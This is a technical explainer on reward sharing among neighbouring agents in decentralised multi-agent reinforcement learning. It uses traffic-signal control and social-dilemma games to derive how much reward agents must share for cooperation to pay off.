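# Reward sharing between neighbouring agents in decentralised multi-agent reinforcement learning

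## Networks of learning agents with local rewards and a shared goal

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in one environment, where each program's actions affect what the others face. Reward sharing is a way to get these programs to cooperate. Each passes part of the reward it earns to its neighbours, so its own reward depends partly on how well they do.

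Traffic lights are a standard test case. Suppose a separate program runs the lights at each junction of a city and is rewarded for keeping its own queues short. Rezaali, Yazdani and Abdoos (2025), in *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result as a cascade, since the queue that one junction discharges flows into the next one downstream. A junction that times its lights only to clear its own queues can starve its neighbours of traffic, or fill the road ahead until the queue there backs up through other junctions. No single program is rewarded for the shared goal of reducing total waiting across the city.

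### Learning from reward

In this field, an agent is a learner that receives an observation at each time step, takes an action and gets back a number, its reward. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents LToS, a method in which agents learn how much reward to pass to their neighbours. In its traffic case, each agent is a junction that observes which of its lights are green and how many vehicles stand or move on each incoming lane. Its action is to choose the next phase (a set of green lights), which holds for ten seconds. Its reward is minus the total length of the queues on its incoming lanes, so the maximum is zero.

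The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is its rule for turning observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. A good policy has to look past the next reward, because holding back one queue now may prevent a worse one later. So the agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of its rewards from now on:

$$r^0 + \gamma r^1 + \gamma^2 r^2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of one received now.

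*A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual definitions of two widely used quantities derived from the return. The value of a situation is the return an agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The action value, or Q-value, is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each situation.

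Q-learning is the classic way to estimate Q-values. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$. When there are too many situations to list in a table, a neural network supplies the estimates. Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the policy directly to raise the return. Often one network, the actor, holds the policy, and a second, the critic, estimates the values used to update it.

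### Many agents on a graph

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. The environment has a state $s$. All $N$ agents choose their actions simultaneously, the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ moves the environment to a new state with some probability, and each agent $i$ receives its own environment reward $r_i(s, \mathbf{a})$. The game is partially observable if agents observe only part of the state, as is normally the case for an agent controlling a traffic light. A single observation is then often a poor basis for choosing an action, and Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, recommends policies that use a history of observations and actions.

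Agents in a network also face a problem that a single agent doesn't, because each agent's environment includes other agents that are still learning. An action that brought a high reward yesterday may bring a low one today because the agent at the next junction has changed its policy.

A networked problem adds a graph. Each agent sits at a node, and two agents can exchange messages only if an edge joins them. Write $\mathcal{N}_i$ for agent $i$ together with its neighbours. The assumption that makes the network useful is one of locality:

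$$r_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = r_i(s, a_{\mathcal{N}_i})$$

Given the current state $s$, an agent's immediate reward depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. The formula still includes the whole state, so more distant agents can affect later rewards. A junction five blocks away can't lengthen this junction's queue in the present step, but it can send a wave of cars that arrives some minutes later. Yi and colleagues restrict sharing to neighbours because agents further off affect an agent's return only indirectly, by changing which states come up.

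Models differ in whether other agents affect an agent's reward directly or through its next state. In *Distributed Scalable Coupled Policy Algorithm for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) make an agent's reward depend on the states and actions of the agent and its direct neighbours, while its state changes only through its own action. Their motivating example is a set of radio links that each raise, lower or hold their transmission power. A link's reward grows with the ratio of its signal to noise plus interference from its neighbours, minus a penalty for the power it uses, so a link that raises its power immediately lowers its neighbours' rewards. In the model that Le and Ta (2026) use for their main results in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, an agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, and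 other agents affect it by influencing its next state. Traffic control seems closer to Le and Ta's model, since a green light doesn't harm the next junction until the cars arrive there.

Models also differ in what an agent may know. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018), an early formulation of the networked problem, lets every agent see the global state and all agents' actions, and keeps only the rewards private. This is a demanding assumption for agents such as traffic lights. Yi and colleagues assume partial observation and let each agent approximate the state from its neighbours' observations or from its own memory.

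### The shared goal

The designers of such a network want the agents, between them, to maximise the global objective, the discounted sum of everyone's environment rewards:

$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^t r_i^t\right]$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the joint policy, the policies of all the agents together, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. Dai and colleagues divide by $N$ to get an average, which leaves the best joint policy unchanged. For traffic, $J$ is minus the sum of all queue lengths over time, which serves as a proxy for the average wait of a vehicle.

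If the shared goal is to maximise the sum of local rewards, a plan that leaves one junction permanently jammed can score well if it helps the others enough, because the sum doesn't depend on how rewards are distributed among the junctions.

### When self-interest works against the goal

If each agent simply maximises its own return, learning may settle into a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Nothing guarantees that such a resting point is any good for the group. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest example, and Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, build it from two rules. A player who defects gains 1. A player who cooperates gains nothing by it but gives 3 to the other player. The payoffs follow, with A's first in each pair:

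| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each gain 1 by defecting, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). Defection is therefore the dominant action for both, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It also gives the pair the lowest total in the table, 2, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

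Willis and colleagues generalise this into a definition. A game is a social dilemma if, for every agent, the group's total reward is higher when that agent cooperates than when it defects, whatever the others do; the agent can do better for itself by defecting; and it prefers everyone cooperating to everyone defecting. The dilemma is strict, as it is here, if defecting is always better for the agent, and partial if defecting is better only against some choices by the others.

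The definition depends on adding up the players' rewards. If outcomes are judged by the worse-off player's payoff instead, the Prisoner's Dilemma no longer belongs to the class, because when B defects, A's switch from defection to cooperation lowers the minimum payoff from 1 to 0.

In a Markov game, an agent cooperates through its whole policy, and can do so to varying degrees. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents on their own rewards in Commons Harvest, where apples regrow more slowly when fewer are left in a patch and never regrow once the patch is empty. All five training runs kept good total rewards with two to four agents, but with five to seven, performance collapsed and the agents quickly ate every apple. An agent that picks an apple gets all of it, but the whole group shares the loss from slower regrowth,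 so each agent's share of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

It is harder to tell whether a given road network is a social dilemma in this strict sense, because the engineer has no payoff table to check. Junctions that each optimise their own reward can also perform badly together for other reasons, such as a lack of information about approaching traffic.

### Own reward or team reward

One of the designer's two simple options is to train each agent only on its own environment reward. This reward is a clear signal because it depends heavily on the agent's own actions, but it gives the agent no incentive to account for its effects on other agents.

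The other is a team reward, where every agent learns from the same total or average. For example, *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) trains all nine junctions of a three-by-three grid on the sum of their local rewards. This fixes the incentive problem. If both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma receive the average payoff, each gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 if one defects and 1 if both do, so cooperating adds 1 whatever the other player does.

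A shared reward makes learning harder. Eight of the nine terms in that traffic reward are other junctions' queues, so when the total improves, a junction can't easily tell whether its own actions helped. This is the credit assignment problem. Le and Ta call the choice between team and individual rewards a "reward dilemma", since the noise of a team reward grows with the number of agents, while individual rewards can train agents to behave in ways that work badly together. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) likewise attributes the weaker results of a shared reward in larger groups to the difficulty of telling which agents contributed.

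### Why not one learner for the whole network?

A single learner that saw everything and controlled every agent would face no dilemma and would pick the cell with 3, 3. Amato sorts methods by how centralised they are: centralised training and execution; centralised training with decentralised execution; and decentralised training and execution.

Full central control is hard to scale because the numbers of joint actions and joint states grow exponentially with the number of junctions. With eight possible phases per junction, nine junctions have $8^9$ joint actions, about 134 million, and a six-by-six grid has roughly $3 \times 10^{32}$. Zhang and colleagues add that in sensor networks or transport systems a central controller may not exist or may cost too much to install. They also argue that all messages would have to pass through it and that it would give an attacker one obvious target.

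Central training with decentralised execution is the usual compromise. Agents train with information they won't have later, typically through a critic that sees the whole network, and then each acts on its own observations. *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses such a critic to train junctions, each of which then acts on what it and its direct neighbours observe. But the critic's input grows with the network, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), which describes the approach as the dominant one, warns that the central infrastructure needed for training may be infeasible in fully distributed settings or where privacy matters. The objection is much weaker for a network small enough to simulate in full, because the simulator can give the critic data from the whole network.

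In the most decentralised designs, each agent trains alone and exchanges nothing. This scales easily and works with any single-agent method. *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (2026) points out that independent controllers have no built-in coordination, while letting them communicate requires more computation and implementation work. A team reward is also awkward here, because somebody has to add up the total and send it to every agent, and an agent that can communicate only with its neighbours has no direct way to learn it.

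### Sharing as a middle course

An agent can, however, observe how well its neighbours are performing, and by the locality assumption these are the agents whose immediate rewards its actions affect. This suggests a reward between a purely individual one and one shared by all agents. Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2026) design such a reward by hand for traffic in *CoordLight*. They penalise each junction for the queues on its outgoing lanes as well as its incoming ones. Because one junction's outgoing lanes are its neighbours' incoming lanes, a junction that moves its queue to a neighbour is still penalised for it. They tested the system on networks of up to 196 junctions.

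Reward sharing gets a similar effect without any special knowledge of roads. Each agent keeps a fraction of its environment reward and passes the rest to its neighbours. The amount shared can vary continuously from nothing, which leaves an agent with a purely individual reward, to an equal split, which produces a team reward if all agents are neighbours. An agent can also give different neighbours different amounts. Willis and colleagues (2023) note that sharing reward with distant agents may be unnecessary where only nearby agents affect one another. In LToS, the agents learn the fractions themselves and can change them from one step to the next, for instance when rush hour begins.

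## The rule for sharing reward with neighbours

In LToS, the sharing weight $w_{ij}$ is the fraction of agent $i$'s environment reward that goes to agent $j$. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of any one giver sum to one:

$$w_{ij} \in [0,1], \qquad \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} w_{ij} = 1$$

Because $\mathcal{N}_i$ includes agent $i$ itself, one of these weights is $w_{ii}$, the retained share. Once everyone has shared, agent $i$ learns from its shaped reward, which is what it kept plus what its neighbours passed to it:

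$$r_i^{w} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} w_{ji}\, r_j$$

Agent $i$ sets the weights whose first index is $i$, but its shaped reward uses the weights whose second index is $i$, and its neighbours set all of those except $w_{ii}$. An agent can therefore use its weights only to make a neighbour's reward depend more on its own, not to make itself more considerate of the neighbour. Willis and colleagues see this as the purpose of sharing, because an agent that gives away reward gives the recipients a reason to help it prosper, and it can end up better off if they change their behaviour enough.

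*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) uses the same rule but lets any agent share with any other. It excludes negative weights because an agent with a negative share of another's reward would gain from the other's losses.

### An example with three agents

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 are in a line, and only adjacent agents are neighbours. In one time step, their environment rewards are 6, 0 and 3, respectively. Agent 1 keeps 50% of its reward and gives 50% to agent 2. Agent 2 keeps 50% and gives 25% to each neighbour. Agent 3 keeps 80% and gives 20% to agent 2.

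| Giver and its reward | To agent 1 | To agent 2 | To agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: 6 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | – |
| Agent 2: 0 | 0.25 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.25 × 0 = 0 |
| Agent 3: 3 | – | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| **Shaped reward** | **3** | **3.6** | **2.4** |

The shaped rewards add up to 9, the same total as the environment rewards. Agent 2 has the largest shaped reward even though it earned nothing in this step.

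If a matrix $W$ holds the weights, with one row per giver, the shaped rewards are $W^{\top} r$. Willis and colleagues write the formula without the transpose, although their matrix also has one row per giver. In the example, $Wr$ would give 3, 2.25 and 2.4, which add up to only 7.65.

The rule works the same way for negative rewards. In the traffic case, a junction's reward is minus its queues, so a junction that shares passes on part of a penalty. If the rewards in the example were −6, 0 and −3, the shaped rewards would be −3, −3.6 and −2.4. Junction 2, which has no queue of its own, would bear the largest penalty and gain the most from helping its neighbours clear their queues.

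An agent shouldn't set its weights to raise its own shaped reward. If nobody's behaviour changed in response, it would do best to keep every positive reward and pass every penalty on to its neighbours. LToS avoids this by using the global objective to train the part of the agent that sets the weights.

### Sharing leaves the total unchanged

The proof takes two lines:

$$\sum_i r_i^{w} = \sum_i \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} w_{ji}\, r_j = \sum_j r_j \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_j} w_{ji}$$

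$$= \sum_j r_j$$

The first line groups the terms by giver instead of by receiver, which is valid because being neighbours is mutual. The second line follows because each giver's weights sum to one.

Sharing leaves the total reward unchanged at every time step, whatever the weights are at that step, so the discounted sum over time is also unchanged. Any joint policy therefore has the same global objective $J$ whether it is calculated from environment rewards or shaped rewards. Yi and colleagues can thus vary the weights from step to step without changing the problem the network has to solve. They object to schemes in which agents add gifts or learned incentives to the environment reward because those schemes do change the problem. Gemp and colleagues use the term "budget balance" for the property that reward is neither created nor lost.

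The weights an agent receives don't have to sum to one. In the example they sum to 0.75 for agent 1, 1.2 for agent 2 and 1.05 for agent 3.

### An unchanged total doesn't align the agents

If every agent keeps all of its reward, the total reward is unchanged and the agents are as selfish as before. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, players who each keep more than three quarters of their payoff still gain by defecting.

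Partial sharing can protect one neighbour and fail another. Agent 2's shaped reward in the example is

$$r_2^{w} = 0.5\,r_1 + 0.5\,r_2 + 0.2\,r_3$$

Suppose agent 2 can take an action that adds 1 to its own environment reward and subtracts 2 from agent 1's, so the network loses 1 in total. Agent 2's shaped reward would change by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it does better not to act. If the action subtracted 2 from agent 3's reward instead, the network would still lose 1, but agent 2's shaped reward would change by 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, so it would do better to act.

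Gemp and colleagues measure the damage from such misaligned incentives by the price of anarchy. For agents that minimise losses, this is the total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total loss that any joint policy can reach. Subtracting each payoff from 4 turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game of losses. The pair then loses 6 in total under mutual defection and 2 under mutual cooperation, so the price of anarchy is 3. Sharing leaves the total in each cell of the table unchanged, so it can't change the denominator, only which cells are equilibria. If each player passes half of its loss to the other, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium and the price of anarchy falls to 1.

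Even agents with identical rewards can settle on a poor joint policy. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) gives an example with two agents that choose between actions $a$ and $b$. Both receive 2 if they both choose $a$, 1 if they both choose $b$, and nothing otherwise. A central learner that controls the probabilities of all four combinations will reach the reward of 2. Two separate learners can get stuck at 1, because once both choose $b$, either would get nothing by switching alone. If they follow the plain gradient, this happens whenever both start by choosing $a$ less than a third of the time. No choice of sharing weights prevents this, since the agents' rewards are already identical.

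### Why only neighbours share

The rule would reproduce a team reward, where every agent learns from the average reward, only if every weight equalled $1/N$. This is impossible on a sparse graph. Agents 1 and 3 in the example share no edge, so agent 1 receives no part of $r_3$, whatever weights the three agents choose.

Yi and colleagues accept this limit because distant agents affect an agent's return only through later states, and sharing between neighbours suits a network where only neighbours can communicate.

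If only immediate rewards mattered, agent 1 could indeed do without $r_3$, since by the locality assumption its action can't change $r_3$ in the same step. It would be enough for each agent to put equal weight on all the rewards in its own neighbourhood. But even this more modest aim can be out of reach. Suppose agent $i$ receives the same fraction $c_i$ of every reward in its neighbourhood. For each giver's weights to sum to one, the line of three agents needs

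$$c_1 + c_2 = 1, \qquad c_1 + c_2 + c_3 = 1, \qquad c_2 + c_3 = 1$$

The only solution is $c_2 = 1$ and $c_1 = c_3 = 0$. Agent 2 would then receive all the reward, and the other two would have nothing to learn from. This happens because the agents have unequal numbers of neighbours. On a ring of four or more agents, each agent has two neighbours, and splitting every reward into equal thirds gives exact alignment. Cooperation doesn't always require exact alignment, however, so agents on the line may still cooperate.

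A bigger gap in the argument for sharing only with neighbours is that agents maximise returns, which include the effects of later states. Suppose traffic flows along the line from junction 1 to junction 3. Junction 1 can release a wave of cars that raises its own reward by 1 now and lowers junction 3's reward by 4 two steps later. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the later loss is discounted to 3.24, so the network's total return falls by 2.24. Junction 1's shaped reward includes half of its own gain but never includes junction 3's loss.

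Junction 1 may be penalised indirectly for some of the harm at junction 3. Junction 2 receives a fifth of junction 3's penalty, which gives it an incentive to hold the cars back. If it does, its own queue grows, and junction 1 receives a quarter of the penalty for that queue. This indirect effect weakens with each link, and it depends on junction 2 having learned to hold the cars back.

### Adding neighbours' rewards instead

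Another approach leaves each agent's own reward whole and adds a fraction $a$ of its neighbours' rewards:

$$r_i^{+} = r_i + a \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i,\, j \neq i} r_j$$

*Spatial Influence-aware Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Transportation System* (2019) uses a version with a separate weight for each pair of neighbours. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2019) extend the sum to the whole network through a spatial discount factor $\alpha$:

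$$\tilde r_i = \sum_{j} \alpha^{d_{ij}}\, r_j$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of edges on the shortest path between agents $i$ and $j$. The factor discounts reward by distance, as $\gamma$ discounts it by time. At $\alpha = 0$ each agent learns only from its own reward, and at $\alpha = 1$ all agents learn from the total reward. Keeping only the terms with $d_{ij} \le 1$ gives the neighbours-only rule, with $a = \alpha$.

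Adding rewards in this way changes the total. If agent $i$ has $n_i$ neighbours, its reward appears once in its own sum and $a$ times in each of theirs, so

$$\sum_i r_i^{+} = \sum_i r_i\,(1 + a\,n_i)$$

With $a = 0.5$, the three agents of the example would learn from 6, 4.5 and 3, which add up to 13.5 instead of 9. More importantly, the agents no longer count equally. The new total multiplies agent 2's reward by 2 and the other two rewards by 1.5. If a change raises $r_2$ by 1 and lowers $r_1$ by 1.2, the network is worse off by 0.2, but the new total rises by 0.2. On a rectangular grid of junctions, the same $a$ gives a queue in the interior 1.5 times the weight of a queue at a corner. The distortion disappears if all agents have the same number of neighbours.

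This matters if a learner maximises the sum of the shaped rewards, as the weight-setting part of LToS does. Agents that each maximise their own $r_i^{+}$ never use that sum. Their behaviour depends on the relative weights of the terms in their own reward, and here the additive rule has an advantage. At $a = 1$, an agent's reward is the plain sum of rewards over its neighbourhood, which includes every immediate effect of its action on the network at full weight. Sharing couldn't achieve this alignment on the line.

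Willis and colleagues raise a different objection, that added rewards are created rather than transferred from other agents. An independent, self-interested party has no reason to adopt a reward that includes others' gains, but it may agree to a transfer that benefits it. The objection has little force when one designer trains every agent, as with a city's traffic lights.

Connections also affect behaviour under the additive rule. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, trained agents with $a = 1$ on several graphs. In one game, Cleanup, apples stop growing unless an agent clears waste from the water supply, and clearing it earns no reward. On a star of five agents, the central agent became a pure cleaner in all five training runs. Its reward included all five harvests, while each outer agent's included only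 its own and the centre's, so the central agent had by far the most to gain from cleaning. In most of the graphs, at least one of the best-connected agents collected the least reward. The edges determined only whose rewards an agent added to its own. All the agents shared one environment, so the outer agents could harm one another without affecting their own rewards through the graph.

### How strongly to discount distance

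Chu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.75 in their 2019 traffic experiments. On a simulated five-by-five grid, their method scored −414 on average, against −845 for a similar learner without their additions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discounted reward, because the method also gave each junction its neighbours' latest policies.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020) varied $\alpha$ separately on two traffic networks and two tasks in which a line of eight vehicles must keep its spacing. For independent learners that exchanged no messages when choosing actions, the best value was 0.9 on both traffic networks, and 0.8 and 1.0 on the vehicle tasks. For NeurComm, their method in which neighbours exchange learned messages, the best value was 1.0 on all four. Their explanation is that an agent with only local information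 struggles to predict rewards earned far away, while messages passed from neighbour to neighbour eventually give it information about the whole network.

These discounts are mild. At $\alpha = 0.9$, an agent in one corner of a five-by-five grid gives the reward from the opposite corner, eight edges away, 43% of the weight of its own. The results suggest that distant rewards can be useful in training, although the lowest $\alpha$ tested was 0.6 and no run limited the sum to the agent and its neighbours. The method also requires every agent to have the rewards of the whole network during training, which sharing between neighbours avoids.

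Yi and colleagues compare the two rules by the ratio of the share an agent keeps of its own reward to the share it receives of one neighbour's. If every agent keeps a share $s$ and splits the rest equally among $n$ neighbours, the ratio is $sn/(1-s)$. For the spatial discount it is $1/\alpha$. In their six-by-six traffic grid, LToS starts with $s = 0.8$, which gives a ratio of 16 for an interior junction with four neighbours. They ran NeurComm with $\alpha = 0.1$, a ratio of 10, to put it on a similar level. Chu and colleagues had found a much higher value, $\alpha = 1.0$, best for NeurComm on both of their traffic networks. The two studies used different road networks, but setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 may have put NeurComm at a disadvantage against LToS.

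## How much reward must be shared before cooperation pays

Sharing reward can't change the total payoff of any outcome, but it can change which outcome self-interested agents reach. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) worked out how much reward agents must give away to change the outcome. Their theory covers social dilemmas in which all agents choose simultaneously, and only once, whether to cooperate or defect. It gives exact thresholds, which depend on the number of agents and on who affects whom.

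### What it takes to resolve a dilemma

Willis and colleagues call a dilemma resolved if an outcome with the highest total reward is dominant. Each agent then does best by playing its part in that outcome whatever the others do, so it doesn't have to predict or trust them.

An older measure, the selfishness level, asks for less. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a fraction $\alpha$ of the group's total to every player's payoff. The level is the smallest $\alpha$ at which some outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium. The two standards come apart in a game called Stag Hunt:

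| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already a Nash equilibrium, so the selfishness level is zero. But mutual defection is an equilibrium too, because a player who expects the other to defect gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Under the stricter standard, the players must share enough reward that cooperating is worthwhile even against a defector. This seems sensible for learning agents, which often start by acting almost at random. An agent whose partner picks at random earns 2 on average from either action, so it could learn either to cooperate or to defect.

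### The threshold for two players

The simplest arrangement is reward exchange. Every agent keeps the same fraction $s$ of its reward and splits the rest equally among the other $n-1$ agents, so agent $i$ learns from

$$r_i^{w} = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The largest $s$ that resolves the dilemma is the game's symmetrical self-interest level, $s^*$.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the first section, a player who defects adds 1 to its own reward and takes 3 from the other player. After sharing, it keeps $s$ of the gain and bears $1-s$ of the loss, so defecting changes its shaped reward by

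$$s \cdot 1 - (1-s) \cdot 3 = 4s - 3$$

This is negative when $s$ is below 3/4. At exactly 3/4, the shaped rewards are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 3 if B cooperates and 1 if B defects, whatever A does. For cooperation to be strictly better, both players must keep slightly less than 3/4 of their own reward. Willis and colleagues give the level as 3/4, the limit itself.

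Apt and Schäfer's measure gives the same result for this game. A player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 1 and lowers the total reward by 2, so $\alpha = 1/2$. Each player then counts its own reward 1.5 times and the other's 0.5 times, the same three-to-one ratio as shares of 3/4 and 1/4.

For Stag Hunt, $s^*$ is 2/3. A player is tempted to defect only when the other player defects, in which case switching to defection raises its own reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 2.

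A lower level means a harder dilemma, but the level can't fall below $1/n$, because at that share every agent learns from the average of all rewards, which by definition rises whenever an agent cooperates. Two agents therefore never need to give away more than half of their rewards, while fifty might have to give away 98%.

Willis and colleagues argue that repeating the game a known number of times doesn't change how much reward must be shared. In the last round no one can reward or punish what a player does, so cooperating must be in each player's interest in that round alone, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. If the game has no fixed end, players can also sustain cooperation without sharing by threatening to punish defectors, but these threats don't remove the bad equilibria.

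### Why equal splitting fails in large groups

Suppose that each agent's cooperation gives $c$ to exactly one other agent, and that defecting instead gains the agent $d$, with $c > d$. If agent $j$'s cooperation benefits agent $i$, then by defecting $j$ changes its own shaped reward by

$$w_{jj}\,d - w_{ij}\,c$$

Only two weights count: the share $j$ keeps and the share $i$ passes to $j$. Under reward exchange these are $s$ and $(1-s)/(n-1)$, so defecting doesn't pay as long as

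$$s \le \frac{c}{c + (n-1)\,d}$$

If agent $i$ instead passes everything it doesn't keep to agent $j$, then $w_{ij} = 1-s$ and the condition becomes

$$s \le \frac{c}{c+d}$$

The limit for targeted sharing does not depend on the number of agents. With $c = 3$ and $d = 1$, each of three agents can keep at most 3/5 of its reward under equal splitting, or 3/4 if it shares only with the agent whose action affects it. Under equal splitting, the limit falls to 1/4 with ten agents and 3/52, about 6%, with fifty, while the limit for targeted sharing stays at 3/4. The equal-splitting limit is so low with fifty agents because each agent passes 1/52 of its reward to each of the other 49, and the actions of 48 of them do not affect it.

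Both formulas match the results of Willis and colleagues for a game they call Cyclical, in which the agents form a ring and each agent's reward depends on its own action and that of the next agent. For three agents, the best weights are

$$W = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row represents an agent that gives away reward. Agent 1 depends on agent 2 and gives it a quarter of its own reward, agent 2 gives to agent 3, and agent 3 gives to agent 1.

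When agents can choose whom to share rewards with and how much to give, the corresponding measure is the general self-interest level, $g^*$. It is the largest value for which some set of weights resolves the dilemma while every agent keeps at least that share of its own reward. In the three-agent ring, $g^*$ is 3/4 and $s^*$ is 3/5.

### When choosing whom to pay doesn't help

In the paper's Symmetrical game, an agent's cooperation is still worth $c$ in total, but all the others benefit equally, by $c/(n-1)$ each. Agent $j$ then does no better by defecting if

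$$w_{jj}\,d \le \frac{c}{n-1} \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}$$

Adding up this condition over all $n$ agents shows that targeting can't help. The sums on the right then cover every share that anyone gives away, which comes to $n - \sum_j w_{jj}$. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w_{jj} \le \frac{c}{c + (n-1)\,d}$$

The average retained share can't exceed the limit for equal splitting, so $g^* = s^*$, which is 3/5 for three agents and 3/52 for fifty. The agents can still choose how to distribute the shared reward, such as by each passing its whole shared part to one other agent, as long as every agent receives as large a share as it gives. But no single recipient gains much from an agent's cooperation, so none has much to offer in return.

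Most networks lie between these two games. Suppose each agent has $k$ neighbours, its cooperation benefits only them, and it splits what it shares equally among them. By the same calculation, an agent can keep at most $c/(c+kd)$ of its reward. With four neighbours, $c = 3$ and $d = 1$, that is 3/7 (43%), however large the network is. In a 2025 summary of their work, Willis and colleagues likewise conclude that the general level holds steady as the network grows if agents mainly affect a neighbourhood, but tends to zero if each agent's number of connections grows with the group.

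LToS agents initially keep 80% of their reward. By the formula, an agent with four neighbours would then benefit from cooperating only if the neighbours gained at least 16 times as much reward as the agent lost by it. If they gained less, the agents would have to learn to share more for cooperation to benefit them.

### Finding the smallest transfer

For games without such a regular structure, Willis and colleagues compute $g^*$ with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the $n^2$ weights and an extra variable $z$, which stands for the smallest retained share:

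$$\text{maximise } z \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_{ii} \ge z, \qquad 0 \le w_{ij} \le 1, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1,$$

$$\sum_j w_{ji}\,\big[\,r_j(D, a_{-i}) - r_j(C, a_{-i})\,\big] \le 0 \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } a_{-i}$$

Here $a_{-i}$ is the actions of all agents except $i$. The bracket is the change in agent $j$'s environment reward when agent $i$ switches from cooperating ($C$) to defecting ($D$). The last line therefore requires that defecting not raise agent $i$'s shaped reward, whatever the others do.

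Each of the $n$ agents needs one constraint for every combination of the other agents' actions. There are $2^{n-1}$ such combinations, so there are $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ constraints of this kind. Three agents need 12, ten need 5,120, and fifty would need about $3 \times 10^{16}$.

In a three-player game with irregular payoffs, the program found weights that let every player keep 49% of its reward, compared with 36% under equal splitting. In another game, designed to time the program, a laptop took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for seventeen, with each added player roughly tripling the time. The size of the payoff table is also a problem, since for thirty players it has around 30 billion entries.

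On a sparse network, most of these constraints are duplicates. In a ring where each agent's reward depends on its own action and those of its two neighbours, agent $i$'s choice changes three rewards, which depend on the actions of only four other agents. That leaves 16 distinct constraints per agent, or 800 for a ring of fifty. In the Prisoner's Dilemma games above, one constraint per agent is enough, because the effect of defecting is the same whatever the others do. Solving the program would still require knowing every payoff in advance, and a designer of traffic lights usually doesn't know them.

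### Distance and hubs

Willis and colleagues also solved two games with more varied connections. In Circular, the agents sit on a ring and everyone plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone else, but the payoffs halve with each step of distance. In Tycoon, one agent plays with all the others, who play only with it. The tycoon must choose a single action for all its games and receives the sum of its payoffs.

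The limits on the retained share for $c = 3$ and $d = 1$ are:

| Arrangement | 3 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, any of the four games | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Best weights, Cyclical | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Best weights, Circular | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Best weights, Symmetrical | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Best weights, Tycoon | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Equal splitting gives the same limit in all four games because each agent passes the same share to everyone, whether or not they affect it. The limit depends only on the total harm a defector causes divided by its private gain, which is $c/d$ in every game.

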